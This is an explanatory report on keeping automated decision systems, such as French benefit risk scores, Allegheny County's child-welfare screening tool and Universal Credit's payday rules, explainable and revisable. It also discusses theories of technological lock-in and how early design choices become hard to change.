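# Keeping automated decision systems explainable and open to revision

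## Automated decision systems, lock-in and revisability: the basic terms

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. Public agencies use them to work out benefits and screen reports of child neglect, banks use them to approve credit, and employers use them to sift job applications. Some systems apply rules that people wrote, while others apply a model, a formula whose weights a computer has estimated from records of past cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), counts both kinds as automated decision systems, whether or not they use artificial intelligence.

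Somebody has to decide in advance what an automated decision system will compute: which facts it reads, what it works out from them, which cut-offs it applies, what period it covers and which cases it treats differently. These choices are the system's *specification*, and they can keep affecting people long after the reasons for them have gone. The two safeguards discussed here are explainability, which means people can find out why a system decides as it does, and revisability, which means somebody can change it.

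The phrase "largely determines" covers many systems that their owners describe as advisory. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely this heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines automated decision-making more broadly, as a process with human and technical parts that begins before any single decision and continues after it.

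### A benefit calculation and a risk score

French family benefits provide an example of each kind. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note from Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, sets out several of the payment rules. A child counts as a dependant only while the child's net monthly income is no more than 55% of the minimum wage. The general family allowance stops when the child turns 20, and housing aid stops at 21. A program that applies such rules compares ages and incomes with the limits, counts the dependants and calculates the amount, and a clerk with the rulebook could repeat every step by hand.

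Even here, the law does not make every choice openly. A program needs a definition of "income" before it can compare income with anything. Claimants of minimum income support and the in-work bonus used to work out for themselves, every quarter, which resources to declare. Since January 2024 they have had to report one standard figure, which employers print on payslips, and since March 2025 the forms have come pre-filled throughout the country. An administrative reform changed the input on which these payments are based.

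The learned example is the fund's risk score, which helps inspectors choose files to check for overpayments. Its statisticians took 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random and marked the roughly 18% in which an overpayment had lasted at least six months and totalled at least €600. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula in which each characteristic of a household multiplies the odds of such an overpayment. In the version for periods before pre-filled forms, a partner without work multiplies the odds by 1.3, and a child over 19 by 1.5. A household with both therefore has roughly double the odds (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95) of an otherwise identical household with neither. Every month the fund scores all claimants and gives inspectors a list with the highest scores first.

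The same five sorts of choice appear in both systems:

| Choice | Benefit calculation | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ages, incomes and make-up of the household | 17 variables for periods before pre-filled forms, 11 for periods after; no gender, address or nationality |
| Target | The amount the law grants | An overpayment of at least €600 over at least six months |
| Threshold | A child's income against 55% of the minimum wage | The €600 and six-month marks, and how far down the list inspectors go |
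| Period | A quarter, for minimum income and the in-work bonus | The previous 24 months, or longer in cases of fraud |
| Exceptions | Reductions or disregards of income after some changes in work | A minimum gap between two checks of one household |

A *parameter* is a value, such as a rate or threshold, that someone can change without changing the structure of a rule. The 55% is a parameter because someone could replace it with 60% and leave the rest of the program as it is. Altering the €600 would change which past files count as examples, so the statisticians would have to estimate the weights again, even though the figure looks like a parameter.

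Choices of this kind are policy decisions, whoever makes them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) cites a health-care score that used the cost of treatment to pick patients for extra care, which produced significant racial bias. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The score's developers had described one threshold for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary". That threshold could have determined whether a family's behavioural health diagnoses raised its chance of being investigated.

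### Lock-in

*Lock-in* means that an earlier choice stays in place because changing it has become difficult or expensive, whether or not it is still the best choice.

A system is not locked in just because it is old. The French fund's previous score was used from the end of 2019 until January 2026, with weights derived from files from October 2015 to March 2017. Cnaf says the score therefore did not reflect a 2019 reform of the in-work bonus or a 2021 reform of housing aid. The model was plainly out of date, but whether it was locked in depends on why it stayed in use. If the agency could easily have replaced it but failed to do so, the problem was neglect, which needs a different remedy from lock-in.

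A rule is also not locked in when a responsible body reviews it and decides to keep it. When the fund rebuilt the score, it examined alternatives to the €600 target and kept the old one. It also deliberately freezes the finished model for several years, because a model that keeps learning from the checks it prompts can reinforce its own biases. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions keep technology open to correction, Tran (2026) accepts such decisions as compatible with correction, provided that the institution documents its reasons and safeguards and can still revise the decision later. A rule is still locked in if the main documented reason for keeping it is that change would cost too much.

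The effect of a fixed number can also change over time. Benefits have risen with inflation since 2018, so €600 is worth less now, and the fund expects the unchanged target to cover a wider population.

*Vendor lock-in*, one of several causes of lock-in, is dependence on a supplier that would be too expensive to leave. Tran lists the usual costs of leaving a cloud provider: rewriting applications for another interface, moving large datasets, and retraining staff. But an agency that owns all its software can still be stuck, for instance because the people who understood it have retired. Another form of lock-in, *interpretive entrenchment*, occurs when software fixes not only a legal requirement but also the designer's reading of it. Courts may come to read a general word in a statute differently over the years, while the program keeps applying the designer's reading.

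### Revisability, and what it is not

*Revisability* is the degree to which those entitled to change a system's rules, model or purpose can do so with reasonable effort and expense. It requires both authority and practical means. Tran illustrates this with two hypothetical hospitals, neither of which can reliably change course. In one, an oversight committee has the authority to order a system suspended, but the hospital cannot safely run the service without it. In the other, switching to a different system would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint.

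Allegheny County's screening score shows how much this differs from correcting a single decision. The score estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years of a report. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as support for the staff who take the calls. At the time of the audit, however, an investigation was the default if anyone in the household scored 18 or more out of 20 and the report included a child under 16. The ACLU gives the hypothetical example of a family whose three children score 5, 10 and 18. Even though the report concerns only the child who scored 5, the family counts as high risk because the highest score applies.

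A supervisor could decline to investigate by using an *override*, a human's power to replace the system's result in a particular case. That would spare this family, but the next family with scores of 5, 10 and 18 would still start as high risk. Revising the system could mean showing staff each child's score separately. The difference between overriding and revising is large across many cases, because the auditors found that the household rule put 33% of Black households in the high-risk group, compared with 20% of other households. The EDPS also notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

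*Contestability* is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision or a system and obtain a response. A successful appeal may correct one case without changing the rule, and an agency may revise a rule that nobody has appealed against. *Reviewability* means that the records let an outsider assess individual decisions and the process as a whole. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises the idea as requiring records of commissioning, model building, the decisions themselves and later investigation. Good records may show which choice caused the harm, but they do not give anyone the power to reverse it.

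In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but this did not make the system revisable because the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### Explainability, source code and readable models

*Explainability* is the degree to which people can be told, truthfully and usefully, why a system decides as it does. Publishing source code does not guarantee it. In January 2026 the French fund published the code of its risk score for the first time. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), readers can see the variables, their weights and how they combine into a score. This is much more than most agencies offer, but claimants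 still cannot tell from the code alone why they were inspected, because inspectors also weigh other information, including the planning of their rounds.

Published code also does not show whether the choices in it are fair. A coalition suing the fund welcomed the code's publication in a statement on the website of the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), but said transparency alone was not enough. The coalition pointed to an internal study from 2025 that it says acknowledged discriminatory effects. In its technical note, the fund reaches the opposite conclusion about the new model and finds its criteria objectively justified. Settling this dispute requires results for different groups and an argument about what justifies them, and the code contains neither.

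An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can read its full working directly. The French regression is an example. Interpretability is a property of the model, while explainability depends on what people learn about it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection whose designers used a technique that keeps only some of the available variables, which usually produces a readable formula. Staff knew what data went in and what the score predicted, but nobody explained to them why a given score was high or low, and an agreement with the county kept the selected variables undisclosed. For models too complex to read, developers often supply a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards and that may be inaccurate.

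Often the failure is more ordinary. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), the French rights ombudsman (Défenseur des droits) criticises the notices that people receive after benefit checks for giving insufficient reasons, a problem that can be fixed without any advance in modelling.

### Why the two safeguards go together

People need to see what a system does to know what to change. For example, for periods with pre-filled income forms, the French score rises by a factor of 2.9 if a claimant corrected the figures downwards by more than €150 a month on average in at least two quarterly forms and the specialist unit has not yet examined the corrections. Some of those claimants will have been fixing genuine errors. Anyone who knows about this factor can argue that the unit should examine corrections before they raise the score, but claimants who do not know about it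 would see only that inspectors visit them often.

The other half of the argument is that an explanation gives people no remedy against a system that nobody can change. It can still help someone correct an error in the data, such as the wrong income on file. But if the data are right and the rule is at fault, knowing the rule does not help. The ACLU found that the Allegheny score used features of a family's past that the family could never alter, so parents could have done nothing about the score even if it had been fully explained to them.

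In an invented case, a town subsidises childcare for families below an income limit, and its program averages income over the past twelve months. Lena lost her job in March and applies in May. The town's rejection letter clearly states her average income, the limit and the period, and adds that she would have qualified on a three-month average. The councillors agree that three months would be fairer, but dozens of other calculations depend on the twelve-month figure, the contractor has gone, and nobody dares change it. The next town uses a model that its staff can retrain in an afternoon. It also rejects Lena, and no one can say why. The staff raise the income limit, which lets in some better-off families but still excludes her, because the problem was the averaging period.

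The first town can explain its system but not revise it, while the second has the opposite problem. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, also considers openness and reversibility together when examining automated public decisions. The argument for pairing explainability and revisability is that they depend on each other, though an agency could reasonably put more money into one of them. Revisability in particular costs money every year. Tran counts staff continuity, migration tests and fallback services among the expenses, and concedes that they may reduce efficiency in the short term.

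The rest of this report is organized around the work of someone responsible for such a system. It starts with how early choices become difficult to change and which of them belong in code at all, then covers writing the rules, choosing a model and keeping records. Next are hearing challenges, carrying out a revision and repairing past decisions, which all rely on those records. The later sections cover contracts and laws, which often determine whether any of this remains possible, and then how much of the report's advice the evidence supports.

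## How an early specification becomes hard to change

When a team first specifies an automated decision system, most of its choices are easy to change because someone only has to edit a line in a document. A few years later, the same change may require a budget, a project team and an amended regulation. The remedy depends on why the system has become hard to change, which varies from system to system. For example, more programmers will not help an agency if its main problem is that nobody remembers what a rule was for.

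### Putting one reading of the law into code

Marco Almada, a legal scholar, developed the idea of interpretive entrenchment while studying *regulation by design*, in which legislators order developers to build a legal requirement into a system. Legislators write these requirements in general terms, which developers must interpret before they can program them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. One team may build the most accurate model it can, while another may accept slightly less accuracy for a model its users can follow. Both may comply, but each has settled part of what the law means in practice, which officials and courts usually do.

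The software then applies that team's reading to every case until somebody rewrites it, even if the courts have since adopted another. Rewriting gets harder as the system grows, partly because it depends on components its owner cannot alter. Even a replacement often has to copy the old behaviour so that connected systems keep working. Software can therefore entrench one team's interpretation. Constitutions are also deliberately hard to change, but later generations can reinterpret their text.

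Almada does not conclude that legislators should avoid regulation by design. He expects small systems to cause little entrenchment, and he grants that people sometimes want a rule to be hard to change. He explains how entrenchment can happen but does not measure how often it does.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how errors arise when programmers translate rules into code. In September 2004 Colorado launched a new computer system for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits, and its programmers encoded more than 900 rules incorrectly. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Citron traces many of the system's hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations to mistranslated rules. In her view, programmers who alter a rule while coding it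 in effect make new policy, without the public notice and consultation that an agency owes when it changes a rule openly.

Colorado's mistakes were easy to challenge because anyone who compared the code with the statute could see that they disagreed. An interpretation of the law that was reasonable when the designers adopted it is harder to challenge. Nobody reports it as a bug, and it becomes wrong only later, when a court or legislature changes what the law requires and the program isn't updated.

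### Choosing before the effects are known

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem would be the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

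Collingridge thought decision-makers should prefer choices they can correct, because better forecasting would not remove the dilemma. A choice is correctable if its mistakes show up quickly, do little damage before they are fixed, and can be fixed quickly and cheaply. He was willing to give up some expected performance to keep choices correctable.

Suppose an agency can buy a simple program for £100,000 that would cost £80,000 to change later, or a more flexible one for £110,000 that would cost £10,000 to change. If the chance of needing one change is *p*, the expected costs in thousands are 100 + 80*p* and 110 + 10*p*, so the flexible program is cheaper on average when *p* is more than one in seven. The agency only has to judge whether a change is more likely than that. It does not need a precise value of *p*, which Collingridge would distrust because he argues that people know very little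 at this stage. For a benefit program that should last twenty years, the chance is almost certainly higher than one in seven.

Following the advice wastes money if nobody uses the flexibility, and people who plan their lives around a rule may prefer one that is hard to change. The dilemma also doesn't explain every late discovery, since some problems were predictable from the start and nobody looked for them.

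### Following the other adopters

An agency may also keep an early choice because many others have made the same one. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how this can happen by chance. In the model, users arrive one after another and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Imagine that the users are public agencies and the technologies are two standards for exchanging case records. Half the agencies naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The value of each standard to a newcomer is:

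| | Standard A | Standard B |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that prefers A | 10 + agencies already using A | 6 + agencies already using B |
| Agency that prefers B | 6 + agencies already using A | 10 + agencies already using B |

At first every agency follows its own preference. An agency that prefers B will choose A only if 6 plus A's users is greater than 10 plus B's users, so A must lead by more than 4 users. Once A leads by 5, every later agency chooses A, whichever it prefers. The same happens in reverse if B leads by 5.

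Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a gambler's winnings on the toss of a coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, analyses the lead in this way. If agencies with no reason to switch follow their own preference, the chance that A wins from a lead of *x* is (*x* + 5) / 10. (The note's equal-odds formula has the two outcomes swapped, but its general formula is right.) A's chance is 50% at the start and rises to 70% if the first two agencies to arrive both prefer A. On average, the contest ends after 25 agencies have chosen.

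After that, small incentives stop working. At the start, a ministry could have brought everyone onto B by paying each newcomer 5 units. When A leads by 20, the ministry must pay more than 16 units to a newcomer that prefers B and more than 24 to one that prefers A, and both amounts rise with every agency that joins A.

These results depend on strong assumptions, which are set out in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). In its model, users must choose as soon as their old equipment wears out, so they cannot wait to see which technology wins. They benefit only from those who adopted before them, and nobody owns either technology or can cut its price to attract users.

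Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, attack the model at these points. They take another of Arthur's examples, in which the first user gains 10 from A and 4 from B, but B is the better choice once there are more than thirty users. If the users know this and expect that many users, they can all choose B from the beginning. If only the owner of B knows it, the owner can subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. Their favourite historical example is the video recorder. Sony's Beta format had almost no competition in the American market for about two years before VHS arrived in 1977. By the middle of 1979, VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one because its tapes ran longer.

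Arthur finds, however, that rational expectations about what later users will do can make lock-in worse, because people who expect A to win have a reason to choose A now. Neither side of the argument fits public agencies well. A ministry can solve the coordination problem by ordering all its offices to adopt a new standard together. But if it does nothing, a better standard may have no owner who would profit from replacing the old one. An agency that depends on a single supplier has a further problem, which is better discussed with contracts.

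### Parts that depend on one another

In the invented town that refused Lena help with childcare, nobody dared to change the twelve-month average because dozens of other calculations used it. Software engineers call this *coupling*. Modular design can reduce it in written rules, but it is harder to avoid in a learned model. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarise the difficulty as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

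Training estimates all of a model's weights together, so each weight depends on which other inputs are present. For example, a linear score might add 2 points for each unit of one input and 1 point for each unit of another. The second input tends to be half a unit higher wherever the first is one unit higher. If a reviewer finds the second input unfair and the agency removes it and refits the score, the weight on the first input becomes 2 + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5. Part of the influence the reviewer wanted to remove has moved to the remaining input, and the scores of people the complaint did not concern have also changed. Sculley and colleagues note that a new sampling method or training setting can have equally wide effects.

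They also describe two habits that add to the problem. When engineers need a model for a slightly different task, they often train a small second model to correct the first one's output. This is quick, but improving the first model can then make the second one worse. After several layers of corrections, the team may be unable to improve any part without harming the whole. Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling its owners, who find out only when they change the model and another service breaks.

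The paper summarises engineers' experience and does not estimate how common these problems are, but it gives a reviewer something to look for. Before estimating how much work it would take to change a rule or an input, the reviewer needs a list of everything that uses it.

### Outputs that come back as data

A risk score helps produce the records used to train its successor, because inspectors can find overpayments only in the files they open. Suppose 10% of households in each half of a city have an overpayment, but the first score directs 80 of every 100 inspections to the northern half. Inspectors will find about eight overpayments in the north and two in the south. If the agency then divides each year's inspections in proportion to the previous year's findings, it will keep sending 80 of every 100 north. Each year's results will appear to confirm the first score, even though the overpayment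 rate is the same in both halves.

Checking 50 random files in each half would find about five overpayments in each and reveal the mistake. The French family benefits fund used this remedy when it fitted its current score to randomly inspected files. Random checks cost money because inspectors spend time on files that look unpromising. An agency under pressure to recover overpayments may be tempted to drop these checks.

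Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a much larger loop. Chatbots learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and then learn from text those users write under the chatbots' influence. Over time, they suggest, this could reduce the variety of people's opinions and entrench false beliefs. They model the hypothesis formally, simulate it with language models as the agents, and examine records of real conversations with GPT models. In those conversations, diversity fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

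The fall in variety is consistent with the loop but does not establish it. A new version may attract different users or new kinds of task, which could also make conversations more alike. A drop in variety is also very different from a false belief that nobody can correct. The study concerns what chatbot users believe, so it offers little direct evidence about systems that decide on benefits or loans. The inspection example is a better guide to those systems, because it relies only on the fact that inspectors see just the files they open.

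### Skills that disappear

An automated system can also outlast the people who could manage without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that industrial plant operators who only watch a machine lose the skill they need to take over from it. Plants could then still rely on operators who had once run the process by hand, but she warned that the next generation would not have that experience.

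A benefits office can lose skills in much the same way as a chemical plant. If caseworkers no longer calculate awards themselves, fewer of them will notice when a result looks wrong, and the office cannot switch off a faulty calculation for three months if nobody can do the work by hand. The programmers who know why the code treats a certain case differently also retire. Unlike a bad standard that everyone has adopted, this loss can be repaired by a single agency through training and regular manual exercises, as long as it starts while someone can still teach the skills.

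### Universal Credit and the early payday

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work. The Court of Appeal heard a dispute about how it treated paydays in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), and the judgment describes in unusual detail how a department defended an early specification.

The Department for Work and Pensions assesses each claimant month by month, counting from the date of the claim. Under the 2013 regulations, earnings for each assessment period are "based on the actual amounts received in that period". Most employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the department, and a computer calculates the award. Claimants who have children, or whose health limits their ability to work, can earn a certain amount, called the *work allowance*, before the award is affected. At the time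 of the case, the award fell by 63p for every pound earned above the allowance.

Danielle Johnson was a single mother who worked as a school dinner lady for £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. She claimed on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job, because the jobcentre told her to apply there and then. Her assessment periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the last but one day of the next. Whenever a month ended on a weekend or a bank holiday, her wages arrived a day or more early and fell into the previous period. The judgment sets out the calendar for 2018:

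| Assessment period | Paydays in the period | Wages counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December – 30 January | None | 0 |
| 31 January – 27 February | 31 January | 1 |
| 28 February – 30 March | 28 February, 29 March | 2 |
| 31 March – 29 April | None | 0 |
| 30 April – 30 May | 30 April | 1 |
| 31 May – 29 June | 31 May, 29 June | 2 |
| 30 June – 30 July | None | 0 |
| 31 July – 30 August | 31 July | 1 |
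| 31 August – 29 September | 31 August, 28 September | 2 |
| 30 September – 30 October | None | 0 |
| 31 October – 29 November | 31 October | 1 |
| 30 November – 30 December | 30 November | 1 |

Someone with a perfectly regular job thus appeared to have no wages in four periods and double wages in three. (The wages missing from the first period had arrived in the last days of 2017.)

The low awards and the high ones do not balance out, because a claimant with no earnings in a period cannot use that period's work allowance. In 2018 the allowance was £192 for a parent who also received help with housing costs. If the parent receives one wage of £472 in each of two periods, the department deducts 0.63 × (£472 − £192) = £176.40 twice, or £352.80 in all. If both wages arrive in the same period, it deducts 0.63 × (£944 − £192) = £473.76 in that period and nothing in the other. The second total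 is higher by 0.63 × £192, or about £121.

Four unused allowances in a year therefore cost about £484, as long as the award never falls to nil. If a double wage reduces the award to nil, the loss is smaller, because the department cannot deduct more than the whole award. Johnson spoke of losing £500 a year. By April 2020 the allowance had risen to £292, and four unused ones would have cost about £736.

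Another claimant, Claire Woods, received £64.91 for a period with two wage payments and £1,281.19 for one with none. Her council tax reduction depended on her Universal Credit, so the low awards also doubled her council tax. She wanted to become an occupational therapist and needed experience in the health service, but it pays on the last working day of the month. She instead took a secretarial job at a livestock auction that was willing to pay her in the first week. According to the judgment, possibly 85,000 claimants had the same clash of dates.

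#### How the rule came about

The department had chosen monthly periods because about three-quarters of employees receive monthly pay. It counted actual receipts because this would reflect the money coming into a household. Slides for a design workshop in January 2012 included an estimate that weekends and bank holidays would affect the timing of 30 million benefit payments a year, but nothing about the same days affecting wages. After the workshop, the minister wanted to let people with monthly pay choose assessment periods that fitted their payday, but the department rejected the idea after further work. The court found no evidence that anyone had told him about the problem of early wages or that he had decided to accept it.

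This case is a poor example of Collingridge's dilemma because the effect was predictable from a calendar, and the designers had already noticed half of it.

#### Automation as a reason to keep the rule

When the claimants went to court in 2018, the department replied that Universal Credit depended on automation, and that a computer could calculate millions of awards every month only from simple inputs, such as the amount received in a period. The department had already spent £1.3 billion on the computer system and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that a second calculator to allow changes to assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of rebuilding the calculator at about £7.35 million, excluding the savings lost to delay. Staff could instead correct each case by hand, with a higher risk of error. Each correction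 would take about an hour and a half, so correcting the cases of 85,000 claimants once would take 127,500 hours.

The claimants had won in the High Court in January 2019. The judges thought that earnings "based on" the amounts received need not equal those amounts, so officials could count a wage in the month it covered. On this reading, the regulations were sound and the department had misapplied them.

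The Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance". The regulation also covers bonuses, advance payments to builders and every other irregular kind of income. If officials had to ask which period each payment belonged to, they would need to make many individual judgments. The High Court had not explained when an adjustment was necessary. The drafters had intended a computer to do the calculation, and the court held that it could consider this purpose when interpreting the words. The phrase "based on" made sense because other regulations listed specific adjustments, such as one for expenses.

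The department's program followed a strict reading of the regulation, and the need to run a program then became one of the reasons for accepting that reading. This influence between law and software runs in the opposite direction from the one Almada describes. An agency that drafts rules with automation in mind should expect courts to treat automation as part of the rules' purpose, which may make a flexible interpretation harder to win later.

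But the claimants also argued that it was irrational to leave the problem unsolved. To succeed, they had to meet a very demanding test and show that no reasonable minister would have struck the same balance. The court weighed the harm of leaving the rule alone against the difficulty of changing it, and this time it rejected the argument from automation. The department's own lawyer accepted that the effect on these claimants was arbitrary and served no policy. The dates of weekends and bank holidays are known far in advance, and the judges could not accept that programmers were unable to make the computer recognise a payday at the end of an assessment period and move the second of two similar wages into the next one. The regulations already contained many later insertions, and the department seemed to have absorbed them all "without fatally upsetting the computer".

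The court left the choice of remedy to the minister, and the government did not seek to appeal to the Supreme Court. Amending regulations came into force on 16 November 2020, less than five months after the judgment and two and a half years after the claimants started their case. They allow the department to treat one of two monthly wages as if it had arrived in a different assessment period.

The speed of the amendment suggests that the rule was easier to change than the department had claimed. The department's witnesses had mostly estimated the cost of large changes, such as a rebuilt calculator or a return to manual work, but the claimants needed only a narrow exception. A reviewer who hears that a change would require a complete rebuild should ask what the smallest useful change would cost.

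### A larger loss that the court let stand

In *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered another mismatch between paydays and calendar months. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a carer at the national living wage, then £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. Her household was subject to the benefit cap, which limits the total a household can receive in benefits. The cap does not apply to claimants who receive at least as much pay in an assessment period as someone working 16 hours a week at the living wage would earn in a calendar month.

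She worked those hours at that wage, but she was paid every four weeks and the threshold was monthly. The threshold was £8.21 × 16 × 52 / 12, or about £569, while four weeks' pay came to about £525. She therefore fell short by about £44 in eleven periods out of twelve, and each time the cap cost her about £490. Claimants like Johnson lost roughly that much in a whole year.

A High Court judge followed the reasoning in Johnson and found the rule irrational. The government appealed, and the appeal court dismissed Pantellerisco's claim. The judges accepted that her loss was serious and that many others must be in the same position. But her pay followed a different cycle from the benefit, whereas Johnson's followed the calendar month, as the benefit did, and had merely arrived a day or two early. To help Pantellerisco, the department would have had to count wages she had earned but not yet received,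 or return to counting hours. Either change would have departed from principles that ministers had chosen deliberately and Parliament had approved.

The department only outlined the practical difficulties and conceded that it was considering reforms, but the court held that the outline was enough to show a real risk to the system. The court also noted that the claimant's side had not proposed a precise alternative. Employers already reported how often they paid each worker, but knowing the pay cycle did not settle how to treat money that had not arrived.

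The smaller loss in these two cases came from a detail that the department could adjust, while the larger one came from the monthly period and the use of actual receipts, on which the rest of the calculation depended. The size of the harm evidently did not decide the cases. Designers therefore have reason to test the most basic choices hardest, with real pay patterns, before anything else relies on them. Four-weekly pay was not rare, since 14.5% of employers in a survey used it for at least some of their staff.

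### When an old choice is a mistake

A choice that survives through these mechanisms is not necessarily a bad one. In the example of the two standards, suppose that 100 agencies all end up on A and that each benefits from everyone who uses the same standard, including later arrivals. Agencies that prefer A then get 110 and the others get 106. If the agencies had split evenly, each would have got only 60, so even those that preferred the other standard are better off locked into A.

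Liebowitz and Margolis base their general objection on this kind of point. They say that the past always limits the present, usually without harm, and that a choice may look wrong in hindsight even though nobody could have known better. They accept a charge of inefficiency only where people failed to adopt a better, feasible alternative that they knew about or could have found out about. The comparison has to include all the costs of change, including administration, so an ideal system that would cost more to introduce than it would save does not count as a better alternative.

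Showing that an agency is locked into a mistake requires more than showing lock-in, which means only that the expense or disruption of change keeps a choice in place. Someone making the stronger claim would have to describe a specific alternative, show that it would work, and provide evidence of what the agency knew and when. They would have to compare the benefits with the full expense and disruption of switching, including new errors and the effects on connected systems. They would also have to show that the rule survives because of these obstacles or the difficulty of coordinating a change, since the agency might have reconsidered the rule and decided to keep it.

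The payday cases show how hard the comparison is. If 85,000 people each lost £484 a year, the total would be about £41 million a year, far more than the department's lowest estimate for rebuilding the calculator. But both figures are rough, and not everyone would have lost four full allowances. An economist adding up gains and losses across society also wouldn't count the £41 million as a gain, because taxpayers would fund what claimants received. The gains would instead come from avoiding debts, court fees and distorted career choices, and nobody estimated their value. Johnson's victory therefore shows that the refusal to act was unlawful, not that it was economically inefficient. Pantellerisco's case lacked a worked-out alternative, the element Liebowitz and Margolis insist on most.

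Their optimism about correction is less convincing for public agencies. They argue that people who would benefit from a better arrangement will pay to bring it about, or that an entrepreneur will organise the change for a profit. Claimants who were borrowing from relatives and using food banks could not pay a government department to amend its software, and no other department offered a different version of Universal Credit. The claimants could ask their employers to move the payday, and two did, without success. A court case eventually worked, with solicitors from the Child Poverty Action Group acting for three of the four women.

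## Deciding what to fix in code and what to leave to human judgment

It took a court case to fix the early-payday problem in Universal Credit, although the designers could have found it by checking paydays on a calendar. A team can prevent some of these disputes by reviewing a specification before anyone programs it and deciding, for each choice, whether the software or a person should make it.

### Listing the value choices

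A value choice is a part of the specification that a reasonable person could have decided differently, leaving some people better off and others worse off. Most value choices concern the inputs, target, thresholds, periods and exceptions. Others are easy to miss because they look technical, such as what the program does when an income field is blank, when two families tie for the last place, or when a sum is a penny over the limit. If the program rejects every application with a blank income field, the agency has in effect adopted a policy of rejecting people who cannot find their payslips, probably without anyone having voted for it.

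The team asks how likely each choice on the list is to change. The past is usually the best guide, so the team can count how often the legislature has amended the rule in the last ten years. It can also look for pending court cases and check whether the rule depends on prices, wages or working habits.

The team also asks whether it can fully specify the choice in advance. A simple test is to have two experienced caseworkers apply the written rule to twenty old files. If they reach the same results and think those results are right, the rule is probably complete. If they both think some of the results are wrong, the rule leaves out something they know. If they reach different results, the wording can be read in more than one way, and a program would apply just one of those readings to everybody.

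A choice that the team can state fully and that rarely changes can become a fixed rule. If it can be stated fully but is likely to change, it should be a parameter. If nobody can state it fully, a person should decide, however stable the wording of the law may be. The invented town that refused Lena help with childcare might produce this list:

| Choice | Likely to change? | Can the town state it fully? | Form | Who may change it, and how |
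|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family must live in the town | Rarely | Yes | Fixed rule | The council, by amending the scheme |
| Income limit | Every year | Yes | Parameter | The council, in its annual budget |
| Months of income to average | When working patterns change | Yes | Parameter | The council, after a test on old applications |
| Staff contact the family if a field is blank | Occasionally | Yes | Fixed rule | The head of service, by published notice |
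| What counts as exceptional hardship | With each unusual case | No | Human judgment | The council amends the guidance; a caseworker decides each case and gives reasons |
| The program may not use nationality | It should not | Yes | Fixed rule | The council, by a two-thirds vote after public consultation |

Fixed rules take little effort to run, but changing them requires programming. Parameters need testing in combination, and ten on/off options allow 1,024 combinations. Human judgment takes staff time, and two caseworkers may treat similar families differently. An agency that leaves everything to judgment avoids lock-in but gives up much of what it wanted from automation.

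Marco Almada's work on interpretive entrenchment helps with the hardest items by distinguishing trade-offs that designers can settle when they build a system from standards that shift as society changes. For example, a team can decide how much accuracy to give up for a model its users can understand, record the reasons, and keep that decision until the next rebuild. But views of what counts as hate speech keep changing, as words become slurs and the people they were aimed at sometimes reclaim them. A filter trained on one year's judgments will keep applying that year's standard.

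Moderators could keep control of a content filter's standard while the software handles most of the posts. They could judge a fresh sample each month, and engineers could retrain the filter when its results drift away from the moderators' judgments. A benefits office has far fewer cases and more at stake in each one, so it can more easily have a caseworker decide what hardship means for a particular family.

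### Who may change each choice

The last column of the town's table names an owner for each choice, because a choice without an owner tends to stay as it is. The owner also has to make sure the software is updated when the law changes. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Targeted Compliance Framework* summarises an Australian investigation into automated cancellations of jobseekers' benefits. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in a report subtitled "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't" that the cancellations were unlawful.

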